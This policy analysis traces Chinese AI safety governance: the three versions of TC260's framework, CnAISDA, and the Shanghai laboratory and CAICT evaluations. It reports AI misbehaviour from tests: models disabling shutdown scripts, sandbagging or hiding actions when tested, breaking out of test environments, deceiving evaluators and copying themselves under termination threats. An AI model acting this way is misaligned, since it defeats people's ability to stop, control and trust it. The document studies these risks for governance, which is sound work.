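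Sheehan reported that Chinese policy advisers often quote an old Party saying that "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If leaders believe this, they would see falling behind the United States as an *anquan* risk, and they can support oversight of AI while pressing companies to build it faster. These goals would conflict if a powerful model proved unsafe and stopping work on it would make China lose its position. The study guide comes closest to addressing this conflict by telling officials not to sacrifice safety for growth. Xi has been less direct, and he did not name a level of danger at which a developer would have to stop in either his 2025 or his 2026 speech.

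## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its three versions

The Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024 without naming any dangers. Two months later, TC260 listed dangers in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It has issued a new version every September since, none of them legally binding. The list has included loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction from the start. The framework has come to treat loss of control as less remote, but its remedies have advanced much less.

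### The drafters

TC260 works under the CAC's guidance, but different bodies have organised the drafting. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write version 2.0, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the acknowledgments list Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories, universities and the most influential technical organisations close to the government.

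TC260 worked on version 3.0 with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre and others, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part. Companies that may later have to meet standards based on the Framework therefore helped to write it. A list of contributors does not show who proposed the passage on loss of control.

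| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Two classes of risk, with matching countermeasures |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A third class of risk, five risk levels, principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | A risk management framework for AI agents, separate entries for agents and robots |

### How the document works

Version 1.0 of the Framework opens with principles, then classifies the risks (section 3), proposes technical countermeasures (section 4) and describes governance measures for ministries, industry and the public (section 5). Section 6 gives guidelines to developers, service providers and users. A table at the end matches each risk to its countermeasures. Version 3.0 keeps this order and has three appendices, on grading risks, managing agents and trustworthy AI.

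Inherent risks include biased training data and models that invent facts. Application risks come from how people use AI, and derivative risks include lost jobs. Version 1.0 has only inherent and application risks, although Geopolitechs credited it with all three classes. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* noted.

### Loss of control, from the last item to the preface

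Loss of control is the last risk listed in version 1.0. It appears among the "ethical risks" as section 3.2.4(c), "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. In a single sentence, TC260 warned that AI might acquire external resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Researchers can try to test whether a model copies itself or gathers resources, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness.

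Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, which makes the danger harder to manage because regulators who expect gradual progress might not see a dangerous ability coming. It also added a fifth principle to the original four, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. A new appendix on trustworthy AI covered loss of control first. Sheehan and Singer quoted its call for "a human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.

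Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered this discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer translated, he wrote that it had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, citing AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. The CAC's website also carried a commentary by Wang Yingchun on human survival. Such commentaries are evidence that the CAC tolerates the subject and show how scholars interpret the text, but they do not bind it to any position.

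The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. In 2021, Gao Wen and his co-authors had discussed the same process as something that might follow the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

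In section 1.1 of version 3.0's principles, TC260 also promised timely action against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), national security, the public interest and people's rights. Version 1.0 had named only the last three. In the introduction to the principles, TC260 also promised to study shared rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but did not list them.

The most concrete change is in section 2.1.1(d), on models that behave in ways their makers did not expect. TC260 wrote that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The framework lists this behaviour among the inherent risks of models, along with invented facts and attacks by hackers.

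A text box gives examples attributed to industry reports. After a user told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. This last example resembles the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the box names no company.

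These are mostly incidents in tests, and none shows a system that people were permanently unable to stop. TC260 did not equate them with an escape from human control, which section 2 of version 3.0 still lists among the derivative risks as something that "may even" (甚至可能) happen. But it concluded that the observed behaviour already challenges people's ability to interrupt AI systems and to trust safety tests. Version 1.0 had treated loss of control as speculation about the future and cited no cases.

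The AI Safety Governance Framework also connects loss of control with cyberattacks. Under section 2.2.3(c), an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack on its own and carry out the attack, with no criminal involved. In severe cases, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

### The agent appendix

AI agents are the main subject of version 3.0. The preface describes AI as moving from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". According to OhmyNews, Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks an agent's computations in cyberspace now affect physical society.

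In section 2.2.1, TC260 divided agent risks into four groups. An agent may have excessive permissions or a stolen identity. It may misunderstand its goal, or an attacker may replace it. The tools the agent calls may be compromised, and its memory may be false or poisoned. Most of these are familiar computer security problems, made worse because agents can act on their own.

The remedies in Appendix 2 are equally practical. According to OhmyNews, they include giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, asking a person to approve high-risk actions, and withdrawing the agent's credentials when it is retired. The commentator compared the scheme to managing an employee from hiring to departure. These controls limit an agent that makes mistakes or falls into the wrong hands, but an agent that looks for ways around its permissions, as described in section 2.1.1(d), is harder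 to control. Binding rules on agents came through other documents in 2026.

### One word for several dangers

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. It distinguished two sides of the ordinary word *shikong* (loss of control): a thing stops following rules or people's wishes, or people lose their ability to operate and manage it.

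The Framework uses "loss of control" even more broadly. Section 3.2.2(a) of version 1.0 says that improper use or an outside attack can cause loss of control in finance, energy or transport systems. Version 2.0 refers to loss of control over knowledge about weapons. Section 2.2.2(d) of version 3.0 warns that one robot going out of control (单体失控) could disrupt a whole warehouse or fleet of vehicles. Counting how often the term appears would therefore exaggerate how much attention drafters give to AI escaping human control. The passages on shutdown, deception and self-improvement are better evidence of that attention.

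### Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge

Version 1.0 was already specific about weapons. In section 3.2.2(c), TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

Version 1.0 proposes three remedies for the weapons risk. Under section 4.1.2(c), developers should keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training data. Under section 4.2.2, they should remove functions that people might abuse and improve their ability to trace who ends up using a system and for what. The closing table lists only the second and third remedies under the weapons risk, and puts the data filter under the general problem of bad or leaking training data.

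Version 2.0 explained the danger in more detail. It warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, in the translation that Sheehan and Singer quoted. It also said that extremists and terrorists might obtain the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing its answer. Sheehan and Singer called the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses.

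Version 2.0 describes the problem of dangerous knowledge better than version 1.0 does, but it repeats one remedy, excluding sensitive data from training, in almost the same words as section 4.1.2(c) of version 1.0. Filtering training data does little against a model that can look up the missing facts elsewhere. The filter will also be incomplete if training inevitably takes in some dangerous knowledge.

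Version 2.0 of the framework was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-source models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how they behave) anyone can download. It warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others, a countermeasure Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

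Version 3.0 describes the weakness more precisely. TC260 notes in section 2.1.1(b) that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open model, and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models there, because one company sets their rules and outsiders can hardly check them. Chinese developers have released many open models, so TC260 had an incentive to find fault with both kinds, but both criticisms are fair.

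### Version 1.0 beside the Beijing red lines

The table compares version 1.0 with the five red lines that the IDAIS scientists had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier.

| Beijing red line, March 2024 | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "Conducting self-replication", 3.2.4(c); nothing on self-improvement | Partial |
| Power seeking | "Seeking for external power" and acquiring resources, 3.2.4(c) | Close |
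| Assisting weapon development | Help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, 3.2.2(c) | Close |
| Cyberattacks | AI that helps people attack, 3.2.1(d), or design cyber weapons, 3.2.2(c) | Partial, since AI does not act on its own |
| Deception of designers or regulators | None | None |

The overlap is good evidence that TC260's drafters were familiar with the international debate about extreme risks. Self-replication and power seeking were not standard subjects in Chinese AI regulation, and officials concerned only with online content would have had little reason to mention them.

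The overlap is much weaker evidence that the Framework borrowed from the Beijing statement itself. An October 2023 preprint by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had already described AI that copies itself and gathers resources, and the Bletchley Declaration had linked AI to biotechnology and cyberattacks. The heading of the Framework's weapons item refers to "dual-use items and technologies", a term from export control. The Framework also mentions missiles and self-awareness, neither of which is among the statement's red lines.

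Version 1.0 does not mention deception, which a drafter working from the scientists' list would have had to leave out deliberately. The scientists also wanted to prohibit certain systems, while TC260 described risks without prohibiting anything.

Section 5.1 proposes registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, but gives no number for it. This is another similarity to the earlier IDAIS proposals, though the CAC was already making companies file their models, so TC260 could have arrived at the idea without the scientists.

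Version 3.0 fills all three gaps in the table, with recursive self-improvement in the preface, deception in section 2.1.1(d) and autonomous cyberattacks in section 2.2.3(c). The drafters refer to reports and tests, not to scientists' statements, so the simpler explanation for these additions is that models had started to behave this way. A delayed effect of the red lines is also possible.

### Wording from Xi's speeches

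Borrowing from the top leadership is much easier to document. The list of remedies and the demand for human control in section 1.5 of version 3.0 match Xi's speech at the World AI Conference two months earlier character for character, judging by the quotations in Xinhua's commentary on the speech.

The preface also takes its guiding principle from Xi's speech, one of whose four points was to strengthen risk awareness and ensure that AI is safe and controllable. The drafters also set out to answer "four questions of the times" that Xi had posed in Shanghai. *From digital to embodied intelligence*, by Lin and Chen, quotes the English version, in which the first two are "How to get along with thinking machines?" and "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?"

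A shared passage this long leaves little doubt that the speech and the Framework are connected. Either TC260 copied the speech, or the same officials supplied the wording of both. Nothing comparable links version 1.0 to the red lines. The heading of section 1.5, however, suggests that wording may also pass from TC260 to the leadership. It contains the four characters 防范失控 ("forestall loss of control"), which Xi used in Shanghai when he told his audience to improve measures for that purpose. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before he spoke.

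Version 1.0 had similarly reused material from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Its proposal for "tiered and category-based management", with tests based on risk levels, follows the Initiative's fifth clause. Its warnings about unilateral coercive measures and interference in other countries' "social systems, and social order" follow the second and fourth clauses. The passage on self-replication and power seeking has no counterpart in the Initiative, so it probably came from experts rather than the leadership.

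### What developers should do about it

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed a modest countermeasure to loss of control. The closing table matches the risk of AI seizing control from humans with section 4.2.4(b), under which AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety should have efficient emergency controls. The measure applies only to these key sectors.

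Under Section 6.3(h), users in the same sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and control. The Initiative had placed that duty on developers, who can change a model's behaviour, whereas a hospital or a power company can usually only switch the model off. The guidelines for developers call for reliable alignment algorithms (methods of making a system follow human values), tests in simulated environments, and the ability to return a commercial product to an earlier version. These steps would help against loss of control, but the guidelines do not make that connection.

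Version 2.0 was more specific about remedies. For "extreme situations", it proposed "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control", as Sheehan and Singer reported. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it immediately. Both work only if the system cannot interfere with them. A year later, version 3.0 described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

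Testing has a similar weakness. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the lead drafting bodies, explained that under version 3.0 companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks, with tests that change as the technology does. These layers help against a careless or dishonest company, but they help less when the model recognises the test and hides what it can do, since all three assessors may see the same false result.

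Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, though the science was immature everywhere.

Version 3.0 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision with some tolerance for error (section 1.1). Promoting innovation remains the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same principles that mention human survival.

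### Grading a risk

In 2024 TC260 proposed grading AI systems but did not explain how. Version 2.0 introduced three criteria: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. It defined five levels, which SESEC translated as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three criteria in section 1.2 and calls for countermeasures that match the grade.

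Suppose that a power company lets an AI agent balance the electricity grid of a province:

- The scenario is dangerous, since a mistake could cut power to hospitals.
- The level of intelligence is high, because the agent plans and acts without approval for each step.
- The scale is large, with millions of households depending on it.

An assessor would probably grade this use as major, or as extremely serious if engineers could not quickly take over. If the company instead used the same model to draft maintenance reports for engineers to check, the scenario would be much safer and the scale much smaller, so the grade might fall to low.

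These grades are only illustrative. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that it asks each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard on the subject.

The grading scheme suits ordinary accidents better than loss of control. A frontier model that a laboratory is still testing has no customers and no application scenario in the usual sense, so only its level of intelligence would point to a high grade. Some of the most worrying incidents described in version 3.0 happened during tests. A grading system for frontier risk would need to give more weight to a model's abilities before deployment.

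### Ideology, sovereignty and chips

Loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and many of the others concern the state more directly. In section 3.2.1(a) of version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security", along with national security and people's lives and property. Section 3.2.3(b) covers "cognitive warfare", meaning the use of AI to shape what a population believes, as well as interference in other countries' affairs and harm to their sovereignty.

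Another item treats American policy as a safety problem. Version 1.0 lists export restrictions by "certain countries" under inherent risks, in section 3.1.3(c), because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. These restrictions are not a defect of the technology itself, but TC260 kept the item in section 2.1.4(c) of version 3.0 and added services to the supplies at risk. In version 1.0, TC260 also told Chinese suppliers to obey export control rules when they provide models abroad, so the drafters objected to other countries' controls rather than to export controls in general.

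According to OhmyNews, the definition of trustworthy AI in Appendix 3 of version 3.0 also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The commentator concluded that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. This contrast is too simple, since the commentator also acknowledged that version 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss. But it explains why one document can warn about both self-improving AI and an interrupted supply of chips.

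The drafters did not rank the risks. Sheehan and Singer expected control of political content to stay in the foreground, and other officials explicitly put it first. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks of AI in a magazine article that HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarised in September 2026. He put political security first, followed by cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, technological monopoly, strains on social governance and changes in warfare, and did not include AI escaping human control.

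### The audience for the Framework

The English texts and the link to Xi's Initiative suggest that TC260 wanted to reach foreign readers. China Daily quoted an expert surnamed Hong, who presented version 2.0 as a sign of China's openness and alignment with international norms.

Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that the main audience was domestic. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, an event for Chinese officials and companies. At the United Nations General Assembly the following week, China instead presented an initiative on spreading the use of AI. Their strongest argument is that version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards, which a text written only for foreigners would not need to do.

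Version 3.0 appeared in the same domestic setting, but PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson mentioned it the day after its release, when asked about American warnings. Version 3.0's principles also promote the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

Some foreigners welcomed version 3.0. In an interview with The Paper, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, praised it for identifying loss of control and malicious use. He gave the interview around a governance forum in China and was arguing for cooperation between Beijing and Washington, so he had reason to emphasise the positive. He also said that many countries know little about China's work on AI governance, which suggests that the English texts had not circulated widely.

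### What it binds

The Framework is not legally binding by itself. In its announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC calls version 2.0 a "technical document" of the standards committee. Officially, it is a benchmark for good practice. Geopolitechs described version 1.0 as a "toolbox" that would lay the groundwork for more detailed rules.

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer reported that standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October. They compared the Framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but expected China to turn its document into binding standards and regulation much faster.

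Labelling came first because it was technically simpler and the CAC already had rules on synthetic content. The passages on weapons and loss of control would become enforceable in a similar way if the CAC added tests for these risks to the standards that companies must meet before launching a model.

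## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the institutes behind it

TC260 wrote its Framework with help from laboratories, universities and research institutes close to the government. In February 2025 a group of such institutions presented themselves in Paris as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its backers described as China's version of an AI safety institute. CnAISDA has mostly represented China abroad. Its member institutes have been more useful to officials at home, because they build tests for dangerous abilities, collect safety pledges from companies and send staff to the committees that draft standards.

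### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to reconstruct how a small group of academics set out to create a counterpart in China.

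The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute surfaced in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists welcomed it in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark. A month later the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, and some people took this as a sign that the leadership might care about frontier risk. Several groups then appeared to compete for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, who had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, used a slightly different name on a slide he showed a UN audience in September, and later led a municipal institute in Beijing.

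*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, October 2024) advised foreign safety institutes on whom to approach while China had no official counterpart. It recommended BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, TC260, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. All but TC260 ended up in or behind CnAISDA.

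CnAISDA debuted at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. Tsinghua's governance institute hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Andrew Yao. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said there and in the *South China Morning Post* that CnAISDA was equivalent to other countries' safety institutes.

The founders linked existing institutions instead of creating an agency. Singer and colleagues argued that this spared the government from "pick[ing] winners" among the competitors and let it decide later who should test or regulate models. Canada, France and India had made the same choice. The Chinese founders included catastrophic risk in their first public document, whereas neither France nor India mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes in January 2025.

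### Members without a budget

CnAISDA brings together universities such as Tsinghua, state-backed laboratories such as BAAI, and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had played little part in international AI policy. The centre coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might handle administration or represent industry's interests among members concerned about safety.

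Tsinghua is CnAISDA's hub, and the association's listed address and telephone number are both there. Singer and colleagues profiled Yao, Xue Lan, Fu and Zeng as the association's builders. All four had already warned foreign audiences about the dangers of AI, and CnAISDA let them do so on behalf of China. Fu's position is informal, since the website does not mention her.

In Chinese, the association is called a "research network" for AI "development and safety" (发展与安全), while its English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues thought the different order might be meant to stress safety to foreigners and development to Chinese readers.

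In June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. The association did not test models, although some of its members did.

Its authority was also unclear. Fu wrote that the network was "established with government support" but did not identify the department. Singer and colleagues guessed that it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Their guess became somewhat more plausible in July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at that commission, told the World AI Conference (WAIC) that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, he was the first official to confirm the government's support in public. This support does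 not give CnAISDA the power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. CnAISDA's English website and Paris launch fit that explanation, as does its later record, which consists largely of events. At WAIC in 2025, it organised the conference's first plenary session on safety. On 18 July 2026, two days after 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, it held a closed-door discussion on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, as Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026).

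Chinese experts also speak abroad through channels other than CnAISDA. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed two Chinese members to its new scientific panel on AI, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Neither is among the four builders, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* described both as focused on applications and capacity-building.

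### What CnAISDA proposed in Paris

The document CnAISDA presented in Paris contains six proposals for international cooperation. It describes the United Nations as the central platform, with safety institutes sharing information about risks and good practice. It says the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. It also proposes that scientists and governments agree on red lines, a term also used in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

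Singer and colleagues reproduced the English and Chinese texts, which differ on warning thresholds. In English, CnAISDA called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version mentions the same risks but calls only for early warning (预警). A foreign reader could therefore expect measurable limits that the Chinese text does not promise. The same paragraph ends with a call for AI to be "safe, controllable, and reliable", so it contains both the scientists' vocabulary and the Party's formula.

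This was still more direct about extreme risk than the Global AI Governance Action Plan that officials released five months later, which does not name any catastrophic danger. But CnAISDA addressed its proposals to governments and the international community, and did not commit its own members to testing any models.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most to turn general warnings into something a regulator could apply. Its main purpose, according to Elmgren and Guest, is to support Chinese industry. It helped produce the July 2024 report on AI safety as a global public good, for which Xue Lan was the lead drafter. Its researchers also built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers whether AI models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

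In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers that is separate from TC260's Framework. It divides risk management into six stages: identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

The thresholds are red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which mark early warnings that should lead to stronger safeguards. To decide where a model falls, assessors consider the setting in which people use it, who might cause harm with it, and what it can do. For example, a model that can explain why a laboratory experiment failed is more dangerous if anyone can use it anonymously, if a group is trying to grow a pathogen, and if its advice is good enough to rescue the experiment.

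Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models in seven risk areas and found that none crossed a red line. The models also stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research, in which systems develop AI without adequate human direction. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, entered the yellow zone for deception or for copying themselves.

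*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas in February 2026, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion between AI agents. It examined 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and systems from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. The table gives the main results in four areas.

| Risk area | Test | Result |
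|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Security puzzles and 32 simulated environments | On the puzzles, models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning |
| Persuasion and manipulation | One model tries to change another's opinion | Newer reasoning models persuaded much better; a training method cut the shift in opinion by up to 62.36% |
| Deception | Training data with a small share of flawed examples | A share of 1–5% was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated subjects |
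| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents that expand their own memory and tools | Agents still reused unsafe tools and exploited flawed goals; safety reminders helped only superficially |

For the fifth area, self-replication, Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which a model faces repeated threats of termination and may try to install a working copy of itself on another machine. This comes close to the Beijing red line on autonomous replication.

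The results on deception and agents matter most for loss of control because they suggest that a little bad data or an agent's accumulated habits could make a system unreliable without its developers intending it, and that instructing the system to behave well would not solve the problem. The reassuring result on cyberattacks was soon out of date. It covered models available by the end of January 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the risk indices on Concordia's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

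The second version of the laboratory's framework, from July 2026, includes red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In November Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer also known as Zhipu, published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argued that developers should set lower warning levels for these models because they cannot monitor or withdraw them after release. It left out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that releasing weights makes that risk worse. Z.AI releases open-weight models, so it was helping to write guidance for its own business.

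### CAICT's tests and the companies' pledges

CAICT is closer to government than the Shanghai laboratory and has more influence over companies. It has evaluated AI systems since 2018 and manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a large industry group. Its Fangsheng testing platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The platform also checks models' answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". Elmgren and Guest read these last two checks as a possible sign of concern about loss of control. They noted that companies take part largely because a good score helps sell their products.

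In February 2026 CAICT added a frontier safety category to its benchmark, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its published results have lagged behind its testing plans. According to Concordia AI, the results published in 2025 covered only invented facts and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' devices, and the tests announced for the first half of that year covered only some of the new categories.

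The alliance also collected the best-known Chinese safety pledges, which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and advance research on frontier safety. Singer and colleagues saw the pledges as a domestic version of the commitments that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu had already signed the Seoul commitments, and 01.AI and MiniMax later did so on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

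The Seoul signatories promised to define levels of risk that would trigger protective action. The Chinese pledges, as Concordia AI summarised them, include no such levels. A revision released at CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025 brought in five more signatories: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. It replaced the pledge on frontier research with a broader one on "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields", which it did not define, and dropped the earlier references to agents and robots. It also added a seventh pledge, which commits companies to take part in global dialogues on AI safety. CAICT has collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the pledges, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company does.

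At the same plenary, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning was much more specific than anything the companies had signed.

### Concordia AI between two audiences

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, explains foreign safety research to Chinese institutions and Chinese policy to foreigners. It calls itself a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" that aims to reduce catastrophic risks from frontier AI. That description, which Tse and colleagues included in the November 2026 framework, does not name Concordia AI's funders.

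It has published work for Chinese readers, including a 2024 report on releasing models responsibly. In March 2024 it and CAICT jointly asked companies for examples of good practice in managing frontier risk, which gave a foreign idea an official Chinese co-sponsor. Kwan Yee Ng, a member of its staff, helped write the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, and is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

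Concordia AI publishes a newsletter and an annual report on AI safety in China for foreign readers, and it has held a forum at WAIC every year since 2024. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the scientists' Shanghai statement in 2025. *Chinese AI*, an interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, lists an article he wrote for *Time*, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S."

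Titles like this are open to the objection that bridging organisations make Chinese concern look greater abroad than it is. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) made a related argument without naming Concordia AI. It responded to Singer, who had described "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries, that the search for common ground should not hide how the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, or how much the Party's idea of AI safety differs from that of freer societies.

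The main problem is selection. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month and identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. Because these figures cover only safety papers, they show that the field exists but not how much weight it carries compared with the rest of Chinese AI research. Singer and colleagues, who were sympathetic to CnAISDA, described it as holding a minority position in a policy world focused on development and competitiveness.

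Concordia AI's reporting is more careful than the objection implies. The organisation pointed out gaps in CAICT's testing, described the company pledges as vague, and called the practical impact of the 2025 Action Plan uncertain. An organisation that only wanted to impress foreigners would have had little reason to publish these criticisms. Concordia AI's facts are therefore more reliable than the impression a steady stream of safety news can leave.

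A fully independent second opinion is harder to find. The Carnegie Endowment, where Singer works, ran a workshop on AI emergencies with Concordia AI and two Tsinghua institutes at WAIC in 2025. The 2026 international report lists both Singer and Ng. The people who assess Chinese concern about frontier AI form a small circle, and some of them also work to encourage that concern.

### Documented routes into official texts

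Standards committees are the institutes' clearest route into official documents. On 20 March 2026 TC260 created an AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair, and the other vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency centre, a police ministry institute and a state centre that tests information security. The group's tasks include proposing a system of AI safety standards, so the head of a laboratory that tests models for deception and self-replication now has a formal role in deciding which standards China writes.

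At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later included grading the security of AI applications, agent safety, protective filters and personal data, but not loss of control.

TC260 has dropped such language before. Experts had managed to get "long-term risks", such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, into a first draft of its technical document on testing generative AI. In 2024 the committee began turning the document into a national standard, which would be more authoritative and matter more to companies. The first draft of the standard left those risks out, Elmgren and Guest reported.

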